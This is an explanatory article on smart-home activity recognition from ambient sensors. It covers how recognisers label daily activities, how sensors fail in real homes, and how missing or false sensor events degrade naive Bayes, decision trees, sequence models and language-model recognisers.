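# Sensor Failure and Deliberate Deception in Smart-Home Activity Recognition

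## What a smart home senses and how software names the activity

Activity recognition in a smart home means inferring what a resident is doing from sensors in the building. Most of the sensors are simple devices such as infrared motion detectors, magnetic contacts on doors and cupboards, pressure mats in beds and chairs, and sometimes a thermometer or a water meter. Researchers call them ambient sensors because they are installed in the home rather than worn. Software called the recogniser assigns an activity label to a stretch of sensor data. The labels usually come from the activities of daily living (ADLs), which are routine activities such as cooking, washing, sleeping or leaving home. The recogniser's main intended use is to help older people live independently for longer without cameras in their rooms.

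A recogniser can make mistakes because its model is poor or because its data is misleading. The data can mislead when a sensor dies or comes loose, a person fakes an activity, or an intruder inserts false events into the network. Following one breakfast through the system helps show where these errors enter.

### From a cupboard door to a label

The log below is invented but follows the format of the public datasets, in which each line lists a time, a sensor and the sensor's new state.

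| Time | Sensor | New state |
|---|---|---|
| 07:12:09 | Cupboard contact | OPEN |
| 07:12:14 | Cupboard contact | CLOSED |
| 07:12:31 | Fridge contact | OPEN |
| 07:12:33 | Motion, stove | ON |
| 07:12:40 | Fridge contact | CLOSED |
| 07:12:52 | Motion, stove | OFF |
| 07:16:20 | Motion, stove | ON |
| 07:16:41 | Motion, stove | OFF |
| 07:17:05 | Pressure mat, dining chair | ON |
| 07:29:48 | Pressure mat, dining chair | OFF |

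The log's ten lines cover almost eighteen minutes, but it is empty for nearly thirteen of them, while the resident sits at the table. The sensors are binary, meaning they have two states, and event-driven, meaning they report only when the state changes. *A Survey of Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (Bouchabou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) explains that this design saves batteries and keeps the wireless network free. The resulting time series has no regular sampling rate, unlike the steady stream from a smartwatch.

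The software next cuts the stream into segments. If somebody has marked where breakfast began and ended, its ten events form a segment of their own. This method can't work in real time, because the recogniser must wait for the activity to end. A second method cuts the stream into slices of fixed length, commonly 60 seconds, and needs no marking. Breakfast then fills 18 slices, 14 of which contain no event. A third method puts a fixed number of events in each window, typically 20 to 30, and gives the window the label of its last event. The ten breakfast events would then share a window with whatever the resident did before.

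No window length suits every activity. P and Plötz (2023), in *Know Thy Neighbors*, point out that walking out of the door takes about five seconds and sleeping can take ten hours. They describe assuming that sensor data is already divided into activities as relying on an "oracle" that knows during operation where each activity starts and stops. Homes have no such oracle. The boundaries between activities are also not sharp, which Bian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition*, count among the basic problems of the field. Waiting for later events can help, but it delays the answer. When the front door opens, for example, the resident may be leaving or only talking to a visitor, and the next few events often show which.

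After segmentation, the software computes features, the numbers the classifier uses. In the baseline method that Bouchabou and colleagues describe, these are the number of events from each sensor, the times of the first and last events, and the duration. A home with 34 sensors therefore yields 37 numbers. For this breakfast, they are 2 for the cupboard, 2 for the fridge, 4 for the stove, 2 for the chair, 30 zeros, two clock times and 1,059 seconds. Later variants give less weight to older events, or to events from sensors that rarely fire together with the most recent one.

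The simplest classifier to follow by hand is naive Bayes. It learns from labelled examples how common each activity is and how often each feature value occurs during it, and then computes for every activity

P(activity | features) ∝ P(activity) × P(feature 1 | activity) × … × P(feature n | activity)

and picks the activity with the highest result. Suppose that only two activities are possible, breakfast and washing up, and that they are equally common. In the training data the fridge opens in 90% of breakfasts and 10% of washing-up sessions, and the chair mat fires in 80% and 5%. With both sensors active the products are 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for breakfast and 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 for washing up, so the recogniser labels the segment "breakfast" with a probability above 99%.

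### Families of recogniser

Naive Bayes classifies each segment separately and assumes that the sensors are independent of one another once the activity is known. A hidden Markov model treats the activity as a hidden state that produces the readings, and it also learns how likely each activity is to follow another. Under this model, an empty segment between two breakfast segments is most probably breakfast too.

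Recurrent neural networks, mainly the long short-term memory network (LSTM), read events one at a time and keep a running summary of them, so the same fridge event can lead to different labels depending on what came before it. A bidirectional LSTM also reads the segment from end to beginning, so it needs the complete segment. Convolutional networks slide small learned filters along the sequence, or across an image with event order on one axis and sensor number on the other. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, note that such images are flawed because the numbering can put sensors from different rooms side by side.

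In a graph model, each sensor is a node, and the links between nodes record which sensors tend to fire together. P and Plötz's network learns these links and keeps only the five strongest for each sensor. It then updates each sensor's representation with information from its neighbours before assigning a label.

Two newer families of methods describe sensor data in words. TDOST, short for "textual descriptions of sensor triggers", turns each event into a description of the sensor's type and location. A pretrained sentence encoder converts the descriptions into vectors, and a bidirectional LSTM classifies the sequence. A classifier trained in one home can transfer to another because "motion sensor near the stove" means the same in any house, unlike "M015". The method in *Thou Shalt Not Prompt* (Dhekane and Ploetz, 2025) requires no classifier training. It writes a short summary of a segment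 (start and end times, duration, two main locations, two busiest sensors), compares the summary's vector with those of one-sentence activity descriptions, and assigns the activity whose description is most similar.

The other method is to prompt a large language model. Cumin, Er-Rahmany and Chen (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation for LLM-Based Human Activity Recognition in Homes*, convert events to structured text and give them to the model ten at a time, with a description of the rooms and a list of permitted labels. The model must return one label per event, and a missing or malformed answer counts as an error. This method needs no labelled data from the home. Dhekane and Ploetz object that a hosted model sends private data out of the house, fails when the service is down and can change its answers between versions. Cumin and colleagues share the privacy concern, so they study models small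 enough to run locally.

### The homes behind the numbers

Most published results use data from a few recorded homes. The Kasteren datasets, named after Tim van Kasteren, cover three homes, A to C, whose residents annotated their own activities by voice through a headset or in a diary. *Human activity recognition from wireless sensor network data* (2011) released the datasets and program code as a common baseline. The larger CASAS collection comes from Washington State University. In the table, the Kasteren figures come from Bouchabou and colleagues, and the CASAS figures from P and Plötz.

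| Dataset | Residents | Sensors | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasteren A, B, C | 1 in each home | 14–21 | 12–22 days |
| CASAS Aruba | 1 | 39 | 219 days |
| CASAS Milan | 1 and a pet | 33 | 82 days |
| CASAS Cairo | 2 and a pet | 27 | 56 days |
| CASAS Kyoto7 | 2 | 58 | 46 days |

Sources differ on these counts. Zhao and colleagues give 35 sensors for Milan, 34 for Cairo and 71 for Kyoto7. *Accurate activity recognition in a home setting*, which introduced the first Kasteren home, reports 28 days of data. Disabling "20% of the sensors" in Kyoto7 can therefore mean disabling about 12 devices or about 14, depending on the count used.

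These homes also have far more equipment than ordinary ones. Bouchabou and colleagues remark that one would not expect to find a contact sensor on a kitchen cupboard, like the one that begins the breakfast above, in a real house. About half of a typical dataset has no activity label and ends up in a class called "Other". Some researchers delete that class and others keep it, and the choice strongly affects the score.

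### Scores on clean data

Accuracy is the share of all segments, slices or events that receive the right label. Precision and recall are calculated separately for each activity. For breakfast, precision is the share of the recogniser's breakfast labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual breakfast activity that it labels as breakfast. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is low whenever either is low.

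Suppose 20 of 1,000 one-minute slices are breakfast, and a recogniser labels 16 slices as breakfast and is right about 12. Its precision is 75%, its recall 60% and its F1 67%, yet it correctly classifies 98.8% of the slices as breakfast or not. The first Kasteren paper shows the same effect in real data, with 95.6% of time slices correct but only 79.4% when each activity has equal weight. Average F1 also depends on how activities are weighted. On Aruba, Dhekane and Ploetz obtain 0.72 when common activities weigh more and 0.48 when all weigh the same.

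The next table gives results from 2025 and 2026. It also includes the 2023 graph model for comparison, because that model worked on the same homes without needing sensor data already divided into activities.

| Source | Recogniser | Score without added faults | Assumes ready-cut activities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | CARE, a network that combines sequence and picture | Accuracy: Milan 89.8%, Cairo 88.9%, Kyoto7 73.3% | Yes |
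| Zhao and colleagues | TDOST, as a comparison | Accuracy: Milan 88.7% | Yes |
| Dhekane and Ploetz | Text matching, no training data | Accuracy: Aruba 71%, Milan 63%, Kyoto7 50%, Cairo 46% | Yes |
| Cumin and colleagues | Prompted Qwen3-32B | F1: MuRAL 53.7%, Marble 37.6% | No |
| P and Plötz | Graph model | F1: Aruba 92.4%, Cairo 88.7%, Kyoto7 88.7%, Milan 80.4% | No |

The rows can't be fairly ranked because the two studies score and divide the data differently. Zhao and colleagues count each recorded activity once, so a night's sleep counts as much as a trip to the toilet. P and Plötz score short windows of time, so long activities dominate. This may partly explain why the graph model does better on Kyoto7 in the seemingly harder test. Zhao and colleagues use 70% of the activities for training and 30% for testing, balanced by type of activity. P and Plötz train on earlier data and test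 on later data, as a working system would have to. They argue that shuffled splits inflate a model's score because neighbouring stretches of sensor data resemble each other.

The benefit of ready-cut segments is clearest for DeepCASAS, a bidirectional LSTM tested in both studies. It reaches a recall of 85.3% on Milan in the tests by Zhao and colleagues. P and Plötz measure an F1 of 45.5% for it on the same home, with the data in time order and no segment boundaries given. The studies also use different measures and label sets, so segmentation does not explain the whole gap, but a score near 90% on Milan clearly comes from an easier task than a deployed recogniser faces.

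Activities are even harder to recognize when more than one person lives in the home. In Cairo, the text-matching method confuses one resident's sleep with the other's. Marble and MuRAL, the two datasets in the language-model test, have up to four people at home at once, and Cumin and colleagues did not ask the model to say which person did what. Model size has a large effect in that test. The smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scores 10.8% on MuRAL, and 50.7% after training on worked examples from the largest. These scores are probably near the low end of what the approach can achieve, because the researchers deliberately kept the prompts simple and Qwen3-32B is small compared with current commercial models.

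### Silence and firing

Two properties of the log affect all of these recognisers. The first is that silence can mean inactivity or a dead sensor, because an event-driven sensor sends nothing in either case. The recogniser still treats the silence as evidence. If the chair mat in the breakfast example dies overnight, the product for breakfast becomes 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and the one for washing up becomes 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The probability of breakfast falls from above 99% to about 65%, although the resident has done exactly what she did the day before. Filling gaps with the last known value, as P and Plötz do, carries a different risk, because a mat that dies while somebody is sitting on it would stay ON in the data indefinitely.

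The second property is that a firing does not show who or what caused it. Universiteit van Amsterdam's *Human behavior modeling using temporal probabilistic models* gives the example of an open fridge, which may mean that someone is getting a drink, starting to cook or unpacking groceries. Only the events around it help to decide which. A motion detector that fires in Milan may have picked up the resident or the pet. The contact sensor on the cupboard registers only that a magnet has moved away from a switch, and everything else has to be inferred.

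False labels can therefore come from failures, staged activities or forged readings. A failure is an unintended fault in the sensing equipment. In a fail-stop failure, the sensor stops reporting. In a non-fail-stop failure, it still reports, but its reports no longer match what happens in the home. A staged activity consists of real physical actions that somebody performs to produce the sensor pattern of an activity that is not taking place. For example, a resident who does not want her daughter to worry might open the cupboard and the fridge at seven and sit at the table for ten minutes without eating. The sensors work and the log is accurate, but the label is false. A forged reading is a sensor value that somebody inserts, deletes or alters in the signal, the device, the network or the hub, which is the box that collects the data. For example, somebody might insert "fridge OPEN" although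 the door never moved. If somebody deleted the two chair events, the log would be the same as if the mat had stopped working or the resident had eaten her breakfast standing up.

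## How sensors fail in lived-in homes

The chair mat in the breakfast example failed overnight and stopped sending data. Sensors can fail in several other ways, and in most of them the sensor keeps reporting.

### Kinds of failure

The mat had a fail-stop failure. A fridge contact sensor whose battery runs out, or a bed sensor that a resident unplugs to free the socket, fails in the same way. The other kinds of failure are non-fail-stop.

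A sensor is stuck when its value stays the same for longer than it should. Borhani, Andalibi and Asgari (2026), in *Tureis*, define the recorded value at time step k as

s if τ ≤ k < τ + Δ, and x[k] otherwise

where x[k] is the original reading, s is a fixed value, τ is the step at which the fault begins and Δ is its duration. If the chair mat jams during breakfast, s is ON and somebody seems to sit at the table all day. The jammed mat sends no further events, so its log looks exactly like that of a mat that died while the resident was sitting on it. Borhani and his co-authors also define outliers, spikes, noise and drift, but these suit thermometers better than door contacts, which have no intermediate values to drift through.

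Changes around a sensor can cause what ElHady and Provost (2018), in *A Systematic Survey on Sensor Failure Detection and Fault-Tolerance*, call moved-location and obstructed-view failures. If somebody carries a bookshelf from the living room to the bedroom with a motion detector still on it, the log shows living-room motion whenever the resident goes to bed. If somebody hangs a coat over the detector in the hall, it misses people walking past. Cleaning, visitors and ordinary use can also knock a sensor out of position.

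A spurious firing is a sensor event that occurs without the human action it normally indicates. Sunlight can set off a motion detector in an empty room. A draught or a pet can close a door and trigger a working contact sensor. A contact can also bounce, so that opening the fridge once produces several events. In one dataset that ElHady and Provost describe, the motion detector in the atrium fired when somebody moved in the dining room.

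Any of these faults can be permanent or intermittent. A dead battery disables a sensor until somebody replaces it, while a weak radio link loses only some events. Sunlight may trigger the same detector every clear afternoon but not at other times of day. Intermittent faults are easy to miss because the sensor may work normally when somebody tests it.

### What silenced the sensors in four homes

The most detailed account of sensor failures in real homes is still *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Successful Residential Sensing Deployments* (2011). Hnat, Srinivasan and colleagues installed over 1,200 sensors in over 20 homes over several years, and analysed failures in four of those homes from January to August 2011.

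The researchers later inferred the causes from gaps in the data. They counted a sensor that reports at regular intervals as down after it had been silent for about five intervals. For event-driven motion and object sensors, they waited 36 hours. They then checked which other sensors had gone silent at the same time. If only one plug-powered sensor was silent, they attributed it to a disconnected plug. If every sensor that needed mains power was silent, they inferred a power cut. When several explanations fitted, they chose the one that accounted for the most silent sensors.

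The table gives the results in sensor-days, the number of silent sensors multiplied by days. A subsystem here is a group of sensors that share a power source, software, a radio receiver and usually a manufacturer. The last column is the sum of the published figures for each home.

| Cause | House G | House H | House I | House J | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole subsystem down | 4,107 | 642 | 4,757 | 274 | 9,780 |
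| Hub down | 5,596 | 0 | 3 | 136 | 5,735 |
| Plug disconnected | 509 | 30 | 474 | 10 | 1,023 |
| Battery dead | 452 | 17 | 168 | 0 | 637 |
| Internet down | 251 | 97 | 178 | 9 | 535 |
| Wireless link lost | 410 | 0 | 122 | 1 | 533 |
| Power cut | 21 | 0 | 87 | 2 | 110 |

Failures of whole subsystems caused the most downtime overall and in three of the four homes. A receiver might fail, or the software that read from it might crash or not restart after a power cut. In House G, the hub caused more downtime, nearly all of it from a single hard-drive failure.

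Plug-in sensors in the study lost about 2.3 times as many days per sensor to disconnected plugs as battery-powered sensors lost to dead batteries. By the paper's own totals, which differ slightly from the table, 93 plug-in sensors lost 1,018 sensor-days, or about 10.9 days each, and 135 battery-powered sensors lost 636, or about 4.7 days each. The study's best-known finding, that sensors were 2.3 times more likely to lose data from being unplugged than from a dead battery, is based on this ratio. Because the ratio compares downtime, it doesn't show that plugs came out 2.3 times as often as batteries died.

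Many of the disconnections had ordinary household causes. Residents unplugged equipment because they needed the sockets. Pets and small children pulled at the wires, and in one home a robotic vacuum cleaner regularly pulled out plugs. In another home, a backup power supply began beeping at 5:30 in the morning during a power cut, so the occupants disconnected all the data-collection equipment, and the researchers lost several days of data.

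The table probably understates the effect of power cuts. The hubs in Houses G and H had batteries that lasted an hour or less, and once these ran out, the method counted the silence as a hub failure rather than a power cut. Downtime also depends on how quickly somebody makes repairs. After a paper deadline on 8 April, the team paid less attention to its alerts, and subsystem failures got worse in all four homes. The method can't detect a sensor that reports the wrong thing, so a detector on a moved bookshelf would count as working.

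### Why failures come together

Many methods for handling failed sensors assume that only one sensor fails at a time. Even if failures were independent, a home would not stay fault-free for long. Kodeswaran, Kokku and colleagues (2016), in *Idea*, modelled the upkeep of 1,000 homes equipped like the first Kasteren home, each with 14 sensors that had a mean life of one year. The following calculation uses that sensor count and mean life, but it is an illustration, not a result from their paper. It assumes a constant failure rate, whereas they used a Weibull distribution, which allows the rate to change with age.

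- The chance that one sensor survives a month is exp(−1/12), or about 92%.
- The chance that all 14 survive is exp(−14/12), or about 31%.
- The chance that at least one fails is therefore 1 − exp(−14/12), or about 69%.

A mean sensor life of one year agrees with what Hnat and colleagues saw while running over 500 sensors in about six homes. At that rate they expected more than one failure a day, and over several months they had only one day without a failure.

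Better equipment can last much longer. *The IDEAL household energy dataset*, which covers 255 British homes, reports battery failures in about 31 of 3,665 sensor boxes, or 0.8%. The research team had overseen manufacturing and chosen batteries meant to last three years. If failures were independent, a home with 14 such boxes would have had roughly an 11% chance of at least one battery failure during the study. These figures cover only battery failures, which caused a small part of the downtime in the four American homes.

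The assumption that sensors fail independently is harder to defend than the assumed one-year life. In those four homes, about 88% of downtime came from failures of subsystems, hubs, internet connections and mains power, which can each silence many sensors at once. Without the hard-drive failure in House G, the share is still about 83%. The method for assigning causes favours shared explanations, but that probably doesn't explain such a large imbalance. Even batteries tended to run out together, so the team could replace them all in one visit after the first one died.

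Backup sensors are less useful when their failures share a cause. Suppose either the fridge contact or the stove detector is enough to recognise cooking, and each is down 10% of the time. Both are down only 1% of the time if they fail independently, but 10% if every outage comes from the hub, in which case the second sensor adds no protection against outages.

Radio interference is another shared cause, and it depends on what the residents are doing. The cheap X10 motion sensors in the study transmitted without checking whether another sensor was using the channel. In a controlled test, the share of messages that arrived fell to nearly 20% with as few as four sensors in range, and some corrupted messages carried the wrong sensor number. Such sensors are most likely to lose events when people are moving around the home, which is when those events are most useful for recognising activities.

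Later field reports also attribute failures to the hub and to people in the home. In a study of nine older adults published in 2024, *Feasibility of Deploying Home-Based Digital Technology, Environmental Sensors, and Web-Based Surveys*, motion and contact sensors captured data on 89.5% of days and bed mats on 71.7%. Most outages happened because the hub computer occasionally went offline and needed a restart. *The SERENADE project* (2025), which monitors people for cognitive decline, reports frequent sensing and network failures. Participants accidentally switched off the hub or removed smart plugs. One patient found a sleep sensor under the mattress and unplugged it after failing to remember what it was, possibly because of cognitive decline.

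The largest recent example comes from hotels. *LoRIS* (2026) reports that someone accidentally unplugged one gateway, the device that relays the sensors' messages, and silenced 235 sensors from 12 January to 15 March 2026. Guests also remove individual sensors from their rooms. The researchers can tell the two cases apart because a removed sensor stops permanently while its neighbours keep transmitting.

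Other projects had fewer problems. *IoT-Based Home Monitoring*, a 2019 report on pilots in older people's homes, followed 80 sensors for 8,970 sensor-days. All scheduled transmissions went through on 91.7% of those days. The sensors stored unsent data and tried again later, and only 17 transmission problems lasted longer than the assumed storage capacity of one day. Participants in a 2025 evaluation, *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, considered the technology generally reliable as long as it was maintained and connected. At one site, however, over 60% of users needed an internet connection, and in some rural areas the installers could not set one up.

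### Simulated faults and what they leave out

A fair test of any method for handling failures needs data labeled with the times when each sensor was faulty. ElHady and Provost knew of no public dataset with such labels in 2018. Researchers therefore usually take an existing recording, treat it as fault-free, and delete or alter some of its events. With this technique, called fault injection, they know exactly which sensor failed and when, and they can repeat the same failure on every sensor in the home.

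The first two columns of the table summarise techniques from the studies that ElHady and Provost reviewed.

| Failure | How researchers simulate it | What the simulation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | Delete all of a sensor's events after a random day | Shared causes, since other sensors on the same hub keep reporting |
| Stuck-at | Set the sensor's value to 1 | Sensors that jam in the OFF state |
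| Moved location | Replace the sensor's events with those of a sensor at the new location | Locations without a sensor, and differences in height or angle |
| Obstructed view | Delete ten days of events | Partial obstruction, when the sensor still detects some movement |
| Spurious firing | Insert events at random times or in every time slot | Causes with a pattern, such as sunlight at the same hour |
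| Intermittent loss | Delete between 10% and 90% of events at random | Losses that cluster when the home is busy |

Some simulations may make a fault easier to find than it would be in a home. For example, simulating a moved sensor by copying another sensor's events can leave the two with identical records, which a real move would be unlikely to produce. Physical tests avoid this problem but take more work. Tests of FailureSense, a system that compares motion detectors with the use of electrical appliances, simulated obstruction in two homes by deleting data and physically blocked the view of five motion sensors in a third.

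In 2026, Borhani and colleagues still used injected faults to test their detector, with data from the first Kasteren home and four CASAS homes. They used 600 hours of data from each home to prepare the model and divided the next 180 hours into 30 six-hour segments. They copied every segment and added faults to the copy, choosing the sensor, fault type and starting time at random. In a harder test, up to five sensors failed at once.

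This is more demanding than breaking one sensor at a time, but each fault is drawn at random independently, so the test doesn't reproduce failures with a common cause, such as an unplugged hub. The six-hour segments are also short for event-driven sensors. If a sensor would not have fired again before the segment ended, deleting its later events leaves the faulty copy identical to the original, and no detector could tell them apart. The original recordings, which are treated as clean, may also contain real faults. Because these faults are unlabeled, detecting one counts as a false alarm.

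Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DyC-STG*, recorded two partly labelled, month-long datasets in a smart-home testbed and say they are releasing them. They labelled by hand the hardware failures they observed and added artificial faults such as spikes and drift, making about 15% of the data anomalous. The 31 sensors measure temperature, humidity and light or detect doors opening. None is a motion detector, so the recordings contain no examples of a blocked view or of sunlight setting off a detector in an empty room.

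## What a failed sensor does to the recogniser

How much harm a failed sensor's silence or false events do depends on the classifier and on which sensor has failed.

### A dead fridge sensor in naive Bayes

Kodeswaran and colleagues report that the fridge sensor in the first Kasteren home records no activation in 5% of cooking episodes and 40% of drinking episodes. A naive Bayes classifier uses these rates to calculate the odds of one activity against the other.

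| Fridge sensor | Probability if cooking | Probability if drinking | Odds, drinking to cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.63 to 1 |
| Stays silent | 0.05 | 0.40 | 8 to 1 |

In a normal cooking episode the resident opens the fridge, and the classifier multiplies the odds of drinking by 0.63. If the fridge sensor is dead, the classifier multiplies them by 8 instead. The fault therefore makes the odds of drinking 8/0.63, or about 13, times as high as they would be with a working sensor.

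The other evidence determines whether the label changes. Suppose everything else, including the time of day and how common each activity is, favours cooking over drinking by 5 to 1. A fridge event raises the odds to about 7.9 to 1, a probability of 89%. With a dead sensor, the odds of cooking fall to 5 to 8, and the recogniser labels the activity as drinking, with a probability of 62%. The label stays correct only if the other evidence favours cooking by more than 8 to 1.

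A fridge sensor that fires falsely in every episode changes the reading in only 5% of cooking episodes and 40% of drinking episodes, because the fridge would have opened anyway in the rest. But it adds a fridge event to every shower and every night's sleep, which a dead sensor would leave almost unchanged. Most sensors are silent during most activities, so one that keeps firing usually corrupts more episodes than one that stops working.

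One fault can also alter several features. If the chair mat in the breakfast log is dead, its count falls from 2 to 0, the last event moves from 07:29:48 to 07:16:41, and the duration shrinks from 1,059 seconds to 272. Naive Bayes treats these three changes as independent evidence, although the same dead mat caused them all.

### The Ulster tests

In *Impact Analysis of Erroneous Data on IoT Reliability* (2019), Moore, Nugent and colleagues at Ulster University measured how erroneous sensor data affects activity recognition. They used the 28-day recording from the first Kasteren home, which covers 14 sensors, 2,120 sensor events and 245 activities. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, a decision tree and a neural network on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

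The researchers prepared the data as binary features, which record whether a sensor fired during a segment, and as numeric features, which record how many times it fired. They trained the classifiers on clean data, then introduced faults into the test data one sensor at a time. For a shut-down, they set all of the sensor's values to zero. For a "fail-dirty" fault, their term for a non-fail-stop failure, they inserted false readings. They tested every combination of 14 sensors, three classifiers, two kinds of feature and two kinds of fault, for a total of 168 tests.

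The table gives the F-measures, another name for F1, before the researchers added any faults.

| Classifier | Binary features | Numeric features |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 96.1% | 92.7% |
| Decision tree | 94.1% | 93.1% |
| Neural network | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Binary features gave naive Bayes and the tree slightly better scores on clean data, but almost every fault did more harm when they were used. For example, when the toilet flush sensor was fail-dirty, naive Bayes with binary features mislabelled 22 activities as "use toilet", and its F-measure fell by 17%. With numeric features, it mislabelled one activity this way, and the reported drop was 0%.

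A binary feature records only whether a sensor fired, so one false flush counts as much as any number of real events from another sensor. The numeric version of naive Bayes multiplies in a sensor's probability each time it fires, so opening the grocery cupboard four times while making breakfast can outweigh one false flush.

The researchers used a different naive Bayes algorithm for each kind of feature, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the features. The binary version counts a sensor's silence as evidence, as in the fridge example, while the numeric version ignores a sensor with a count of zero. The numeric version's resistance to faults may therefore come partly from the algorithm. The finding is more convincing because the neural network showed the same pattern with one algorithm for both kinds of feature. The size of the false reading also matters, but it is unclear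 which of the values tried in the numeric data (zero, one, the median and the maximum) produced each reported result.

The scores with no failed sensors are also unusually high. Kodeswaran and colleagues tested naive Bayes on the same home with a different split of the data, and it recognised none of the dinners. The exact drops in score in the Ulster tests may therefore not apply even to another experiment in the same home.

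The fail-dirty test doesn't represent every jammed sensor. A jammed contact sensor stops sending events, so a recogniser that counts events would treat it as if it had shut down, unless the software fills gaps with the last known value.

### Faults near the top of a decision tree

The decision tree was affected most. Its F-measure with binary features fell from 94.1% to 86.4% with shut-down faults and to 67.8% with fail-dirty faults. The paper's abstract gives the loss as 24%, but the fail-dirty figures show a drop of 26 percentage points, or 28% of the original score.

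A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each answer determines which question comes next. The tree that Moore and colleagues trained began as follows:

1. Did the bathroom door sensor fire? If it did, the tree skips the front door.
2. If it did not, did the front door sensor fire? If it did, the label is "leave house", whatever the other sensors report.
3. If neither fired, the tree goes on to the remaining sensors.

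If the front door sensor always reads 1, the decision tree labels every activity that reaches its front door check as "leave house". This fault cut the tree's F-measure by 75%. Toilet use was mostly unaffected because the tree checks the bathroom door first and sends those episodes down the other branch. The fault did much less harm to naive Bayes and the neural network, which combine all the sensors before choosing a label and were more than 30% more accurate than the tree in this test.

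If the front door sensor is dead instead, only episodes in which somebody uses the front door can take a different path through the tree. Most activities do not involve the door, so their paths stay the same. Faults in the washing machine, cup cupboard and microwave sensors had no effect on the tree.

Moore and colleagues tested one tree in one home, which is limited evidence for their conclusion that decision trees are fundamentally unsuitable for activity recognition with such sensors. They did not test a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees built from different samples of the data and sensors. A forest would probably be less vulnerable, because the same sensor would not be near the top of every tree. A single tree does have this weakness, though, and it can't be detected from the tree's score on clean data.

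The researchers also used the losses to rank sensors by importance, so that carers would know which to check first. They compared this ranking with the chi-square statistic, which measures how strongly a sensor's readings depend on the activity. For naive Bayes with numeric features, the two had a correlation of 0.81. This is useful because anyone with labelled data can calculate chi-square without simulating faults.

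Chi-square can't replace the fault tests, though, because it scores each sensor separately. Two cupboard sensors that always fire together could both get high scores, although the recogniser would lose little if one of them failed. A sensor's importance also depends on the classifier, as the front door example shows.

### Missing and extra events in a sequence

A hidden Markov model can still identify the right activity during a short fault because it combines the sensor readings with the probability of one activity following another. Suppose there are two activities, and from one time slice to the next the resident continues the current one with probability 0.95 and switches with probability 0.05. A fault makes each affected slice favour the wrong activity by 8 to 1.

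The model can label those slices wrongly only by switching to the wrong activity and back again, which makes the sequence less likely by a factor of (0.95/0.05)², or 361. Each bad slice multiplies the odds of the wrong activity by 8. Two bad slices give a factor of 64, which is too small to change the labels, but three give 512, and the model labels all three wrongly. A recogniser that must answer immediately labels a slice before any switch back, so only the first switch, a factor of 19, counts against the wrong activity, and two bad slices are enough to cause an error.

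This protection is much weaker against a dead sensor, which can supply the same misleading evidence throughout an activity. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) reports a similar difference between scattered and sustained losses of data from wearable sensors. The F1 score of a Transformer, a type of neural network for sequences, fell by 1.6 points when individual readings were missing at scattered times, by 5.6 when a whole sensor unit failed, and by 8.3 when one axis of movement was missing. Wearable sensors report continuously, so these figures are a poor guide to the effect of losing data from door contacts and motion detectors.

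Other sequence models learn the order of events. If a resident usually opens the fridge, then the grocery cupboard, then the plate cupboard, a missing grocery event creates a direct step from fridge to plates that may have been rare in training. A false event in the middle of the sequence creates two unfamiliar steps, one into it and one out of it. Kodeswaran and colleagues blame this dependence on order for their hidden Markov model's weak results, since people often vary the order even when every sensor works. A false event also changes the running summary that an LSTM uses to process later events.

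A failed sensor can distort the event window before classification begins. If each window holds 20 events, a fridge contact that bounces and sends ten extra events pushes ten real ones out. A missing event lets in an older one, which may belong to the previous activity.

Zhao and colleagues found that deleting some events can improve recognition. Their filter removes events from sensors that fire rarely during an activity compared with that activity's busiest sensor. When they added it to DeepCASAS, the bidirectional LSTM, accuracy rose by about 8% on Kyoto7 and 3% on Milan, but by less than 1% on Cairo. Their own model's accuracy at recognising eating in Milan rose from 66.7% to 80.6%.

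These gains suggest that sequence models are sensitive to stray events, but they don't show that the deleted events were faults. Some came from sensors in the kitchen, where the resident may really have been moving. A filter like this can also delete a rare event that matters, such as one opening of the front door among many movements in the hall. The researchers say that image-based recognisers generally handle noise better, because the image smooths over missing or false events. The image also loses some detail about timing.

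### Motion near the stove and a language model

Misleading events affect language models too. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a six-minute window from the Milan home and asked it to reason step by step. According to the dataset's label, the resident was working.

The window contained motion near the desk, washer, piano, armchair, fridge and stove. GPT-4o interpreted the desk motion as a sign of work or reading, the fridge motion as a strong sign of a food-related activity, and the stove motion as a sign of cooking. Its final answer was "kitchen activity".

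The sensors were working, so this case shows sensitivity to misleading events rather than to faults. Fiori and colleagues explain that motion sensors alone do not reveal what someone is doing. A trained classifier might have learned from labelled examples that this resident walks around the house while working, but GPT-4o had only general knowledge about kitchens and desks. Its written reasoning also leaves out how long each sensor was active. If GPT-4o ignored duration when it reached its answer, a moment near the stove could have counted as much as several minutes at the desk.

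This single example doesn't show how often such errors occur. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models might interpret the same events differently. The researchers left CASAS homes out of their main tests because these homes rely heavily on motion sensors. On data from homes with more varied sensors, such as pressure mats and drawer contacts, the method reached a weighted F1 of 0.80 on the Marble dataset, and 0.97 and 0.75 on the two homes in the UCI ADL dataset.

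A language model can also make a wrong label sound convincing. In one Marble example, a trained classifier labelled watching television as "taking medicines". The language model explaining this result wrote that the resident's hand movements suggested a medicine bottle or a pill, but the data showed only hand movements and presence in the dining room. If a faulty sensor had caused the wrong label, an explanation like this could make the fault harder to notice.

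### Activities that depend on one sensor

Dinner in the first Kasteren home triggers six sensors, and Kodeswaran and colleagues found eighteen combinations of sensors that could identify it. Because of this redundancy, dinner can still be identified when one sensor is missing. The researchers call a sensor "critical" for an activity if accuracy falls below a chosen level without it, and "grave" if the activity then becomes impossible to detect. The front door sensor is grave for leaving the house, because that activity triggers no other sensor.

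In the Ulster tests, naive Bayes recognised all 18 test cases of leaving the house on clean data and none after the front door sensor shut down. The other two classifiers also failed to recognise the activity. Changing the classifier cannot solve this problem if the missing sensor was the only one that recorded the event.

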